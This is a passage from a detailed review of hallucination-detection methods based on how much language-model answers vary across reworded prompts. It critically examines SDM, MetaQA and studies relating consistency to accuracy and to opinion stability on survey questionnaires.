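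The comparison may not be entirely fair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues write that they set every model to temperature 0.1 in all experiments, but they also write that SelfCheckGPT did best at 0.5 in preliminary tests. It isn't clear which setting they used for the main results. At 0.1, most samples would be nearly identical, so SelfCheckGPT would have few contradictions between them to detect.

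MetaQA is also hard to apply to opinions. If the model replies "Not sure" to every version of "The town should build a tramway", the score is exactly 0.5, and MetaQA counts the verdict as a hallucination. Yang and colleagues designed the method to detect factual errors and suspect that it works best on purely factual questions.

### How Semantic Divergence Metrics work

SDM comes closest to measuring hallucination in free text by rewording the prompt. Halperin, its author, uses "confabulation" in yet another sense, for a response that is wholly or partly unrelated in meaning to the prompt, which includes any documents supplied with the question. He argues that semantic entropy can penalize answers for varying when the prompt called for variety, so a better measure should take the prompt's content into account.

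The method starts with M paraphrases of a prompt and N answers to each. Halperin used ten paraphrases with four answers each, so every prompt had forty answers, all from GPT-4o. A program splits the paraphrases and answers into sentences and converts each sentence into an embedding. It then clusters all the sentences together, so a cluster, or "topic", can contain sentences from both paraphrases and answers. This gives each paraphrase two distributions, one for the share of its own sentences in each topic and one for the share of its answers' sentences.

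The main score, S_H, combines three quantities:

S_H = (0.7 × JSD + 0.3 × W) / H(P).

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the topics of a paraphrase and the topics of its answers, averaged over the paraphrases. H(P) is the entropy of the topics across all prompt sentences. Halperin divides by H(P) to make prompts of different complexity comparable.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of all the prompt sentences and those of all the answer sentences. It is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the points in the other. For example, two prompt sentences might lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and two answer sentences at 1 and 5. Moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 5 gives an average distance of 2, while moving 0 to 5 and 2 to 1 gives an average of 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. Unlike JSD, W doesn't depend on the clusters, and it accounts for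 how far apart two sentences are.

Halperin also reports the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the answers' topics from the prompts' topics, again divided by H(P), and calls it "semantic exploration". Because this divergence isn't symmetric, a topic that is common in the answers but rare in the prompts adds a lot to it, while one that occurs only in the prompts adds nothing.

### Results from seven prompts

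Halperin ran two experiments. The first used three prompts with increasing creative freedom: a factual summary of the Hubble Space Telescope, an interpretive summary of *Hamlet*, and a fictional ethical dilemma about a society run by an artificial general intelligence. The second used four prompts of different kinds, including a second Hubble summary.

| Prompt | JSD | Wasserstein distance | Prompt entropy | S_H | KL, scaled |
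|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, 150 words | 0.449 | 0.816 | 1.92 | 0.292 | 7.15 |
| *Hamlet* | 0.485 | 0.878 | 1.83 | 0.330 | 5.14 |
| AGI dilemma | 0.663 | 0.850 | 1.21 | 0.592 | 19.56 |
| Hubble, 100 words | 0.233 | 0.667 | 1.87 | 0.195 | 1.72 |
| Keynes and Hayek compared | 0.168 | 0.671 | 2.25 | 0.142 | 0.86 |
| AI trends and forecast | 0.120 | 0.742 | 1.92 | 0.160 | 0.03 |
| Particle physics in Baroque music | 0.094 | 0.728 | 2.59 | 0.110 | 0.02 |

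In the experiment on creative freedom, S_H was lowest for the Hubble prompt, higher for *Hamlet*, and highest for the AGI dilemma, as Halperin had predicted. In the other experiment, the factual summary scored highest, and a prompt he designed to force a hallucination scored lowest. That prompt asked how quantum chromodynamics, a twentieth-century theory of quarks, influenced eighteenth-century composers.

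Halperin describes the answers to the music prompt as a consistent "evasion strategy" and concludes that his framework measures instability, not factual correctness. The prompt is also a flawed test of hallucination, because it tells the model to supply a fictional name for the main theorist and a date between 1700 and 1780, so a model that invents a theorist is following instructions.

More importantly, nobody labelled the answers as hallucinated or not, so the experiments can't show how often high-scoring answers are false. They cover only seven prompts and one model, and Halperin doesn't estimate how much the scores would change if he ran them again. The two Hubble prompts suggest that scores could change quite a lot with the details of the request. Both are requests for a short factual summary of the telescope, but their scores differ by 0.097, more than twice the difference between the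 longer Hubble summary and *Hamlet*.

The formula also affects the results in ways that have little to do with the answers. Dividing by prompt entropy lowers the AGI dilemma's score from 0.72 to 0.59 and *Hamlet*'s from 0.60 to 0.33, so most of the final gap between them comes from the prompts. Halperin chose the weights so that JSD would contribute about 60% of the score on average, and he says calibrating them separately on the two experiments gave nearly identical weights. But according to the figures in the table, JSD contributes about 59% in the experiment on creative freedom and only 33% in the other.

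The very large KL values need careful interpretation. The AGI prompt has three sentences, so any topic in it has a share of at least one third. If the answers used only those topics, the divergence couldn't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the same holds for any three-sentence paraphrase. The reported value is about 23.8 bits before scaling. KL divergence is infinite whenever an answer contains a topic that the prompt lacks, so programs usually replace zero with a tiny number. Halperin doesn't say what number he used, though it largely determines how big the large values get. KL can still indicate that answers contain new topics, but the difference between 5 and 20 may not mean much.

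Halperin also argues that semantic entropy failed on these prompts, partly because it was higher for the 150-word Hubble summary than for the other two prompts in that experiment. However, he describes semantic entropy as clustering sentences, while Farquhar and colleagues cluster whole answers. His figures are consistent with his description, since four whole answers can have an entropy of at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, but his average for the 100-word Hubble prompt is 2.23. Clustering sentences gives an answer with five sentences on five topics 2.32 bits, even if the model repeats it word for word every time. This baseline therefore measures variety within an answer as well as disagreement between answers, so its failure is weak evidence against the original method.

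### What the SDM score responds to

The deeper problem is that S_H doesn't measure spread. Suppose the sentences in longer prompts about the tramway are half about traffic and half about cost, and the model gives forty identical answers, each half about traffic and half about local shops. The answers have no spread, but the JSD between prompts and answers is 0.5 because the answers leave out cost and add shops. If the point about shops is true and relevant, including it raises the score even though it makes the answer more useful.

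Suppose all forty answers discuss traffic and cost in equal parts, but twenty claim that a tramway would reduce traffic and twenty that it would increase it. If the clustering groups both claims under traffic, the JSD is zero, even though at least one set of answers must be wrong. The Wasserstein distance would reflect the contradiction only to the extent that the embedding model separates the two claims.

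A false answer that the model gives consistently can score well for the same reason. The prompt about Baroque music already mentions quark confinement, gluon fields and figured bass, so an answer that repeats these terms stays close to the prompt. Halperin attributes the low score to the stability of the answers, but echoing the prompt's vocabulary would also have produced a low score.

Rewording plays only a small part in this method. The program computes one JSD for each paraphrase and averages them. Two paraphrases with divergences of 0.2 and 0.8 therefore give the same average as two with 0.5 each, although the wording made a difference only in the first case. Detecting between-prompt spread would require comparing the answers to different paraphrases directly.

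Short prompts cause a more practical problem. The original tramway question is a single sentence, and ten paraphrases of it might all fall into one topic. The formula would then divide by a prompt entropy of zero. If one of the ten fell into a second topic, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, and dividing by it would roughly double the score.

The reasoning behind SDM is stronger when the task is to summarize or answer from reference documents in the prompt. For these tasks, Halperin suggests comparing the answers only with the documents, not with the instructions. New material in an answer is then likely to be unsupported, which is a recognized kind of hallucination. However, a summary that reversed one of the documents' findings could still stay close to them because it would cover the same topics.

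### The Semantic Box

Halperin combines S_H with the scaled KL divergence in a four-way classification he calls the Semantic Box. He doesn't treat a high or low S_H as good or bad in itself. In the examples below, S_H comes first and KL second.

| | Low KL | High KL |
|---|---|---|
| **Low S_H** | Convergent response: a trivial echo or a confident hallucination (Baroque music: 0.11, 0.02) | Faithful interpretation (*Hamlet*: 0.33, 5.14) |
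| **High S_H** | Faithful factual recall (Hubble, 100 words: 0.19, 1.72) | Creative generation (AGI dilemma: 0.59, 19.56) |

Halperin classifies Hubble as having a high S_H and *Hamlet* a low one, but Hubble's score is 0.19 and *Hamlet*'s is 0.33. No single threshold could produce both classifications. The 150-word Hubble prompt also has a higher KL than the *Hamlet* prompt, so a request for facts would count as more exploratory than a request for interpretation.

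The AI forecast has values of 0.16 and 0.03, which put it in the same box as the Baroque music prompt. That box is for trivial echoes and confident hallucinations, but Halperin considers the forecast a valid prompt with stable answers. To separate the harmless cases in this box from the dangerous ones, he proposes that a second language model judge whether each prompt is trivial, or instead complex or nonsensical. A forecast is not trivial, so this filter would probably mark it as a suspected hallucination.

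Halperin accepts that no fixed threshold will work across tasks. He recommends calibrating SDM for each field before use, on examples with labelled hallucinations, and proposes a larger study with hand-labelled answers. This plan is reasonable, but needing labels removes much of the method's appeal for tasks that have no answer key. The four boxes also remain hypotheses for such a study to test.

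### Follow-ups and other uses of rewording

Halperin has published two follow-ups, again as sole author. *Topic Identification in LLM Input-Output Pairs through the Lens of Information Bottleneck* (2025) replaces the clustering step with one that chooses topics to be as informative as possible about the relation between prompt and response. *Semantic Faithfulness and Entropy Production Measures* (2025) proposes a new faithfulness score from 0 to 1 and demonstrates it on summaries of 10-K filings, American companies' annual reports to their securities regulator. Distance from the prompt makes most sense for tasks like this, which have a reference document. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent evaluation of SDM.

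Two studies show what a more direct test could look like, although neither tests rewording. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses Wasserstein distance, but measures it between pairs of answers to the same prompt, so identical answers have a distance of zero, and compares the resulting scores with labels of whether the answers were correct. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) uses labels to separate genuine answers from hallucinated ones and measures the distance between the two distributions. It then shuffles the labels at random to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the real distance exceeded this baseline on 81% of the 200 prompts. A similar design with several wordings per prompt would fill the main gap in Halperin's evidence.

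*OpenHalDet* (2026) tests many hallucination detectors on the same tasks, but it doesn't settle how rewording compares with resampling. It defines consistency-based methods as those that compare several responses to the same input, which excludes comparing answers to reworded prompts.

Some researchers reword the prompt but compare the model's internal states instead of its answers. *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (2025) measures how much these states differ between phrasings of the same query. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence distinguished hallucinations from other answers, while KL divergence was high in the middle layers for both. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a related method, Shaking to Reveal, which adds noise to prompts and looks for changes in the internal states. Evaluators can't use either method if they have access only to the model's text output.

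The clearest recent example of pooling answers across rewordings is *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), which detects ambiguous questions rather than hallucinations. It rewrites a question by fixed rules, such as swapping a word or adding a prefix that changes the tone. The rules change only surface features, because a model rewriting the question might narrow it to one interpretation. The method then pools the answers to the original and all the variants and computes a single dispersion score, which it treats as a sign of ambiguity.

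This plausibly explains the spread on the tramway question. "Replace car lanes" could mean all of them or only some, and each wording might lead the model to one meaning. The model's verdicts could then differ because it interpreted the question differently, and each could be accurate under its own interpretation. An evaluator who sees a wide pooled spread would have to read the answers to tell whether it came from different interpretations or from fabrication.

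## What does the spread say about accuracy when the answers can be checked?

The simplest way to test whether spread indicates hallucination is to measure it on questions that have an answer key. Suppose an evaluator asks, in several wordings, what year a town opened its tramway, and the right answer is 1994. A model that answers 1994 every time is stable and right, and one that answers 1987 every time is stable and wrong. If the model gives several different years, the evaluator has to choose which one to grade, such as the most common year or the answer to the original wording. The model is then unstable and right if that year is 1994, and unstable and wrong otherwise.

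If a model gives two different years for the same event, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The model may also repeat the same wrong year, so agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. Using spread to detect errors therefore raises a false alarm when the model answers correctly but changes its answer under rewording, and misses an error when the model repeats it. The method's value depends on how common these two cases are.

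### Unstable answers are wrong more often

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, report enough data to cover all four cases. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 130 prompts: 50 school math problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, and the researchers took its most common answer as final. The wording of each prompt never changed, so this experiment measures within-prompt spread.

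| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers agree | 381 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Answers differ | 38 | 61 | 61.6% |

A final answer was more than six times as likely to be wrong when the five answers differed than when they all agreed. But an evaluator who trusted every unanimous answer would have missed 40 of the 101 errors.

The constraint prompts make the method look better than it is. A program checked whether each response obeyed the constraint, and Arana and colleagues computed the entropy from the program's verdicts. Anyone with such a program already knows which responses are wrong and doesn't need the entropy. Judging by the accuracy figures for each task, these prompts account for 30 of the 101 errors. Entropy separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.68 on the math problems and 0.66 on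 the multiple-choice questions. The two lower figures are a better guide to tasks where no program can check the answer.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports similar results with free-text answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 across three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. In a pilot study, one of the models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, gave ten identical answers in about 12% of the cases where it hallucinated.

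That is much less than the 40% of errors that were unanimous in Arana and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ten answers have more chances to differ than five, and written answers vary more easily than choices from a fixed set of options. Semantic entropy is also zero when ten answers state the same falsehood in different words, so it probably misses more than 12% of the hallucinations completely.

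Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the misses by training the models on several differently phrased versions of each correct answer. This improved detection in nearly every test. For LLaMA3 on the dataset used in the pilot, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to between 0.75 and 0.76, depending on the type of training. The extra variety changed the meaning of the answers mainly when the model was wrong. This suggests that some models repeat a wrong answer because training made their output uniform, rather than because they firmly learned the falsehood. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore have quite different spreads.

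### Steady accuracy can hide changing answers

Rewording a whole benchmark often has little effect on a model's overall score, even when it changes many individual answers. Ganesh and colleagues showed this with 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.84% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points between orders, but its choice changed at least once on 60.54% of the questions. (The paper's text gives the standard deviation as 0.23, which its table lists for a different model.)

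Accuracy stays level because the model gets some questions newly wrong and about as many others newly right. A model that guessed at random on 1,000 questions with five options each would get about 200 right each time, with a standard deviation of about 13 questions, or 1.3 percentage points. Its accuracy would look steady, even though over 20 attempts it would change its answer to almost every question.

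The 60% figure needs some care because it comes from shuffling the answer options, not from paraphrasing the questions. A model that tends to pick the first option will change its answer when the order changes, even if it would give the same answer to any paraphrase of the question. Med-HALT also includes questions about images that the models never see. One asks for the classification of "the following lesion", and Llama3-8B-Instruct switches between four options because it can only guess without the image.

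Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy on Med-HALT as Llama2-13B-Chat, 34.55%, but changed its answer on only 31.03% of the questions. An evaluator without an answer key might reasonably have concluded that the more stable model was more accurate.

Ganesh and colleagues use a self-consistency threshold of 0.8 to sort errors into consistent and inconsistent ones. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, most errors were consistent. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct keeps naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, but the correct answer is Claudette Colvin. On Med-HALT, a much larger share of errors were inconsistent, and many of these involved numbers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, the same model answers one, two, three or four depending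 on the order of the options.

Some of the consistent errors may be faults in the answer key. For a TruthfulQA question about American winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, the key lists Feynman and Michelson as correct. The model chose Feynman and Fermi, which counts as an error even though Fermi became a US citizen.

These models date from 2021 to 2024, and all chose their answers from a list. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in free-text answers from 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of math problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Each model then answered every wording once, without random sampling.

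Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across wordings (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the result for the original wording, and up to 47% of questions had conflicting results across wordings. Taking a majority vote across wordings also hardly improved accuracy. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote.

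Some of this instability is between wrong answers and declining to answer. GPT-3.5's result with the original wording differed from its most common result on 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions. It answered 9.1% correctly with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, so at most 15.9% of questions could have a mismatch involving a correct answer. On at least 5.9% of questions, then, the model must have switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. The mismatch rate also misses switches from one wrong answer to another, because all wrong answers get the same label.

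Imperfect paraphrases may also explain part of the change. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. People who checked a sample of about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. The remaining 2–8% is about as large as the drop in accuracy, though Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

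*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. The results for the most stable system, SlideChat, suggest that stability isn't a reliable sign that an answer rests on evidence. Its accuracy didn't measurably fall when the researchers removed the slide or replaced it with a different one, so its stability probably didn't come from the slide.

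### Do detectors find consistency instead of correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues go further and conclude that hallucination detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". They tested four detection scores on each model's answers to the default prompt:

- Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen option is according to the model.
- Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.
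- Surprisal compares the model's internal representation of the question with that of the question plus the answer.
- SelfCheck is the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Despite the name, it doesn't compare several samples as SelfCheckGPT does.

Each score was averaged separately over each model's right and wrong answers, which gave 16 pairs of averages per score. A Wilcoxon test then estimated how likely such differences would be if the score did not tend to be higher for either group. The same procedure was used to compare consistent and inconsistent answers. The table shows how many scores had a p-value below 0.05.

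| Benchmark | Separates right from wrong | Separates consistent from inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The conclusion fits TruthfulQA well, which makes sense because models often confidently repeat the same misconception. On the other two benchmarks, most scores also separated right answers from wrong ones. For SelfCheck on Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, the evidence was stronger for correctness (p = 0.001) than for consistency (p = 0.058).

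The p-values can't show which separation is larger. If the averages differ in the same direction for all 16 models, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/2¹⁶, or about 0.00003, regardless of how large the differences are. A small p-value here means that a difference recurs across models, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the score would catch. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide some of the scores' predictive power. Separate AUROCs for correctness and consistency would allow a direct comparison.

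The appendix repeats the tests with a consistency threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8. This should change only which answers count as consistent, but the p-values for correctness also change, for reasons that aren't clear. Only four of the twelve are below 0.05, compared with six at 0.8.

It seems safe to draw the narrower conclusion that, in these models, the scores tracked consistency more reliably than correctness, and failed to track correctness on a benchmark of misconceptions. Since all four scores use a single prompt, the result also suggests that an evaluator can partly predict which answers will change under rewording without rewording the prompt.

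### Retrieval can raise accuracy and spread together

Retrieval-augmented generation, a common remedy for hallucination, searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tested it on Wiki-FACTOR and on FEVER, a benchmark in which models judge whether claims are true. Their search method ranked Wikipedia passages by the words they shared with the prompt, and they compared results across ten paraphrases.

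Retrieval increased the number of consistently right answers. But many questions whose answers had been consistently wrong began to get inconsistent answers, and fewer changed from inconsistent to consistently wrong. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the search, which can return a different document when the question is reworded.

Retrieval can reduce a model's self-consistency by similar amounts whether it helps or hurts accuracy. In one example, Llama3-8B-Instruct had to complete a passage about a bar owner called Tarracino, and predominantly chose an option with the wrong retirement year, 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document with the right year, 1989, and the model corrected its answer. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 because the model was now sometimes right, but an evaluator who looked only at the spread would wrongly conclude that retrieval had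 made the model worse. In another example, self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49 because irrelevant documents led the model away from the right answer.

Changes in the retrieved document explain inconsistent answers better on Wiki-FACTOR than on FEVER. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved document for 73% of the questions with inconsistent answers, compared with 27% of those with consistently right ones. On FEVER, the figures were 93% and 88%. Since the document usually changed there even when the answers stayed right, a new document alone can't explain the inconsistent answers.

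### Errors that rewording can and can't correct

Kim and colleagues tested whether rewording can bring out the right answer from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on free-text questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For every question a model got wrong, they tried paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings. With ten paraphrases and no instruction inviting the model to express uncertainty, 36% of the errors were persistent and 62% were wording-dependent. In the remaining 2%, the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once.

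Persistent errors can also be unstable, so they are not the same as the stable and wrong answers in the four cases. They also differ from the consistent errors that Ganesh and colleagues count. Suppose the right answer is 1994, and a model says 1987 nine times and 1994 once. Ganesh and colleagues would call this a consistent error, but Kim and colleagues would call it wording-dependent because the model was right once. The 36% therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors a measure of spread would miss.

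This may explain why detectors based on uncertainty missed persistent errors no more often than wording-dependent ones. Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 methods, including seven of these detectors, which missed an average of 34% of persistent errors and 36% of wording-dependent ones, with large differences between methods. Across all 14 methods, persistent errors were slightly harder to detect.

The gap is much clearer for correction. The seven methods corrected 29.5% of the wording-dependent errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on persistent errors, correcting about 20% of those they detected.

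Kim and colleagues argue that this gap isn't just a result of their definitions, because the methods used only the original prompt and not the rewordings. That answers only part of the objection, because a question can count as wording-dependent only if the model has some chance of answering it correctly, and any method that has the model answer again benefits from that chance. On persistent errors the chance is close to zero, so a gap would appear even for a method that just drew a new answer at random.

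When Kim and colleagues included a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of persistent errors without any expressed uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%. So even where no rewording produces the right answer, inviting the model to express uncertainty can sometimes reveal an error that an evaluator would otherwise miss. However, an error no longer counted as persistent if the model expressed uncertainty under even one of the conditions. The classification also leaves out questions that the model answered correctly the first time, so it doesn't show how often the same instruction would make the model express uncertainty about a correct answer.

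### Could the right answer be a lucky guess?

Kim and colleagues take a right answer to at least one rewording of a question as a sign that the model can access the relevant knowledge. Faghih and colleagues similarly treat the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording as an approximate upper limit on what it knows. But with enough attempts, a model could also guess the right answer.

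Suppose a model can only narrow the opening year of the tramway down to 20 equally likely years, and picks one at random for each wording. It has a 5% chance of being right each time. The chance of at least one right answer in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ,

which is 40% for ten attempts and 79% for thirty. Kim and colleagues' full design combines 30 paraphrases with three instructions and five decoding settings, so a question can get up to 450 attempts. These attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to give similar answers to similar prompts, but the number still leaves a lot of room for luck.

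For the median wording-dependent error, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%. These correct answers could be lucky guesses when there are few plausible options, as with a year or a choice between two rival inventors. Luck is less likely when the answer is an unusual name, which a model could hardly produce by chance even once in thirty attempts.

Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more predictable than the original question did. The paraphrases are therefore unlikely to have contained hints, but the model could still have guessed. Their labels settle at about ten paraphrases, which is somewhat better evidence against guessing, because a model that guessed on every question would keep producing new right answers as the number of attempts grew.

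A direct test would be to sample each rewording many times. Right answers should cluster under a certain wording if that wording gives the model access to the fact, and should appear at about the same rate under every wording if the model is guessing. The evaluator would compare between-prompt spread with within-prompt spread, this time for correctness.

Even if the model has the knowledge, a user may not be able to benefit from it. Someone who tries six wordings and gets one right answer also gets five wrong ones, and can't tell which is right without an answer key.

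### More stable and still wrong

Flouro and Chadwick made a model's answers more stable across paraphrases but less accurate, whereas stability and accuracy should tend to rise together if spread is a good measure of accuracy. They compressed Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, by removing some of its parameters in stages and training the rest to reproduce a larger model's probabilities. With 32% of the parameters removed, the average share of paraphrases to which the model gave its most common answer rose from 23.8% to 55.9%.

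Across ten wordings of a question asking for the largest planet, the original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and no answer appeared more than twice. The compressed model replied "the largest planet is the sun" six times out of ten. This made it three times as stable by this measure, even though its most common answer was wrong.

Flouro and Chadwick sensibly conclude that nobody should optimize stability without also checking accuracy. Their explanation that compression made the model settle on wrong or incomplete facts, "yielding stable but wrong answers", is harder to accept. On their set of 50 factual prompts, stability fell from 0.440 to 0.232 after compression, and the share of prompts on which at least eight of ten wordings agreed fell from 10% to zero. Both figures should have risen if the model had generally settled on wrong answers. The sun example shows that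 a model can become more stable and wrong, but that doesn't seem typical of how compression affected this model's factual answers.

The main result, a gain of 32 percentage points in stability, also looks less impressive next to the two separate tests. On 50 math problems, stability rose only from 0.296 to 0.316, and in the other test it fell by 21 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Neither of its tables reports accuracy, although Flouro and Chadwick write that stability should always appear alongside accuracy. They also have a commercial interest in the result, since they work at SparseTech, which develops the compression method and has a patent pending.

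*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports a larger set of stable errors. Of the models tested, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate. On 77 of 200 multiple-choice questions from one medical exam dataset, it chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles. Its accuracy across the study's datasets was between 33.0% and 43.5%, so these stable errors are probably more than half of its errors on that exam.

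The study concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, while Arana and colleagues find that unstable answers are wrong far more often. Both results can hold because they rest on different comparisons. The comparison between Gemma 2 and the other models shows whether a more consistent model is more accurate, whereas Arana and colleagues' AUROC figures show whether each model's unstable answers are wrong more often than its stable ones. A model may repeat many falsehoods consistently and still be less accurate on the questions where its answers vary. Spread is therefore more useful for deciding which of one model's answers to check than for deciding which of two models to trust.

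### Results from newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used the newest models and tested them on families of logic questions. Each family contains a base question and several reformulations, which range from putting the question in the passive voice to rewriting its logical structure.

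GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both had a base accuracy of 98.9%, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4-mini on only 60.3%. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but didn't improve GPT-5.4's overall. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, was consistent on 96.9%.

Simple rewording caused few of these failures. The passive voice was the easiest change for most models, while rewriting the logic of a question can make the question harder, which goes beyond rewording as defined here. Much of the inconsistency also came from questions about quantifiers, such as "all" and "some". Without those questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning had an accuracy of 99.7% and was consistent on 97.7% of the families.

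For a very accurate model, inconsistency is a poor guide to whether the answer to the original question was wrong. GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent on 39.7% of the families but got only 1.1% of the original questions wrong. Even if all those errors were in inconsistent families, they would account for less than 3% of them. In the rest, the model got the original question right and must have made its mistake on a reformulation.

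## How much do answers to subjective questions change with the wording?

A subjective question, such as whether to build a tramway, has no answer key, so researchers can only measure how often a model's answer changes and which changes to the prompt cause it. Most have done this with questionnaires written for people.

### Forced choices and free text

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to force a choice. When ten models were given the test without such prompts, the one that chose an option most often, a version of Mistral 7B,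 did so for only 75.8% of the propositions. Three of the four GPT models never chose one. Of 100 sampled answers that didn't pick an option, 95 emphasized that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

To test the effect of wording, Röttger and colleagues used Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that most often complied when forced to choose an answer. They asked about each proposition in ten wordings, once each, at temperature zero. The wordings differed very little. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions (37%), and Mistral did so on 14 (23%). These percentages measure ambiguity as defined earlier, except that changes between "agree" and "strongly agree" don't count.

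They then asked the same two models for free text, using ten prompts such as a request for a blog post about the proposition. Each prompt still told the model to take a clear stance, and GPT-4 classified the answers. GPT-3.5 now contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. Free text may look more stable here partly because the models disagreed with most propositions, which leaves less room for contradictions. In a sample of 200 hand-labelled answers, 79% expressed disagreement. The prompts also changed the setting, for example from an opinion piece to a podcast, so they tested more than paraphrasing.

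Changing the format had a more consistent effect. For 19 propositions with GPT-3.5 and 23 with Mistral, the model agreed under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed under most free-text prompts. No proposition showed the reverse pattern. Random variation would have produced some shifts the other way, so the effect of the format looks systematic. An evaluator who pooled both formats could find a wide spread even if the answers within each format did not vary.

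*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which language models did not show the tendency to agree that people sometimes show in surveys, or other human response biases. Such a tendency may therefore not explain the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The research also found that models react to changes in wording that do not affect people's answers, so experience with human surveys may be a poor guide to which rewordings are harmless.

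### Are opinions less stable than facts?

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared opinion questions with questions that have known answers. The researchers tested four families of open models on three sets of each kind. The opinion sets included the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. All questions were multiple choice, and the temperature was zero. The researchers altered the prompts in seven ways and calculated the share of variants that produced the most common answer, which is the same formula as Flouro and Chadwick's PC@k.

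| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Subjective questions were less stable under every kind of change, but most of the gap came from changes to the answer options and layout. For the four changes that affect only words or spelling, the averages were close, at 0.94 and 0.92. A free-text prompt has no options to reorder or relabel, so the overall gap is probably larger than an evaluator should expect from rewording an open-ended question.

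The scoring may also account for some of the difference. Kamal and colleagues count "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers, so a model can score as inconsistent without switching between agreeing and disagreeing. As with the shuffled exam questions, a model that tends to pick the first option can also appear to change its opinion when the options are reordered.

A model's answers can be just as inconsistent when the same prompt is repeated without rewording. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes two models that answered the same questions five times each at temperature 0.2. On a subjective task, more than half of the questions received inconsistent answers, but both models were highly consistent on mathematical reasoning.

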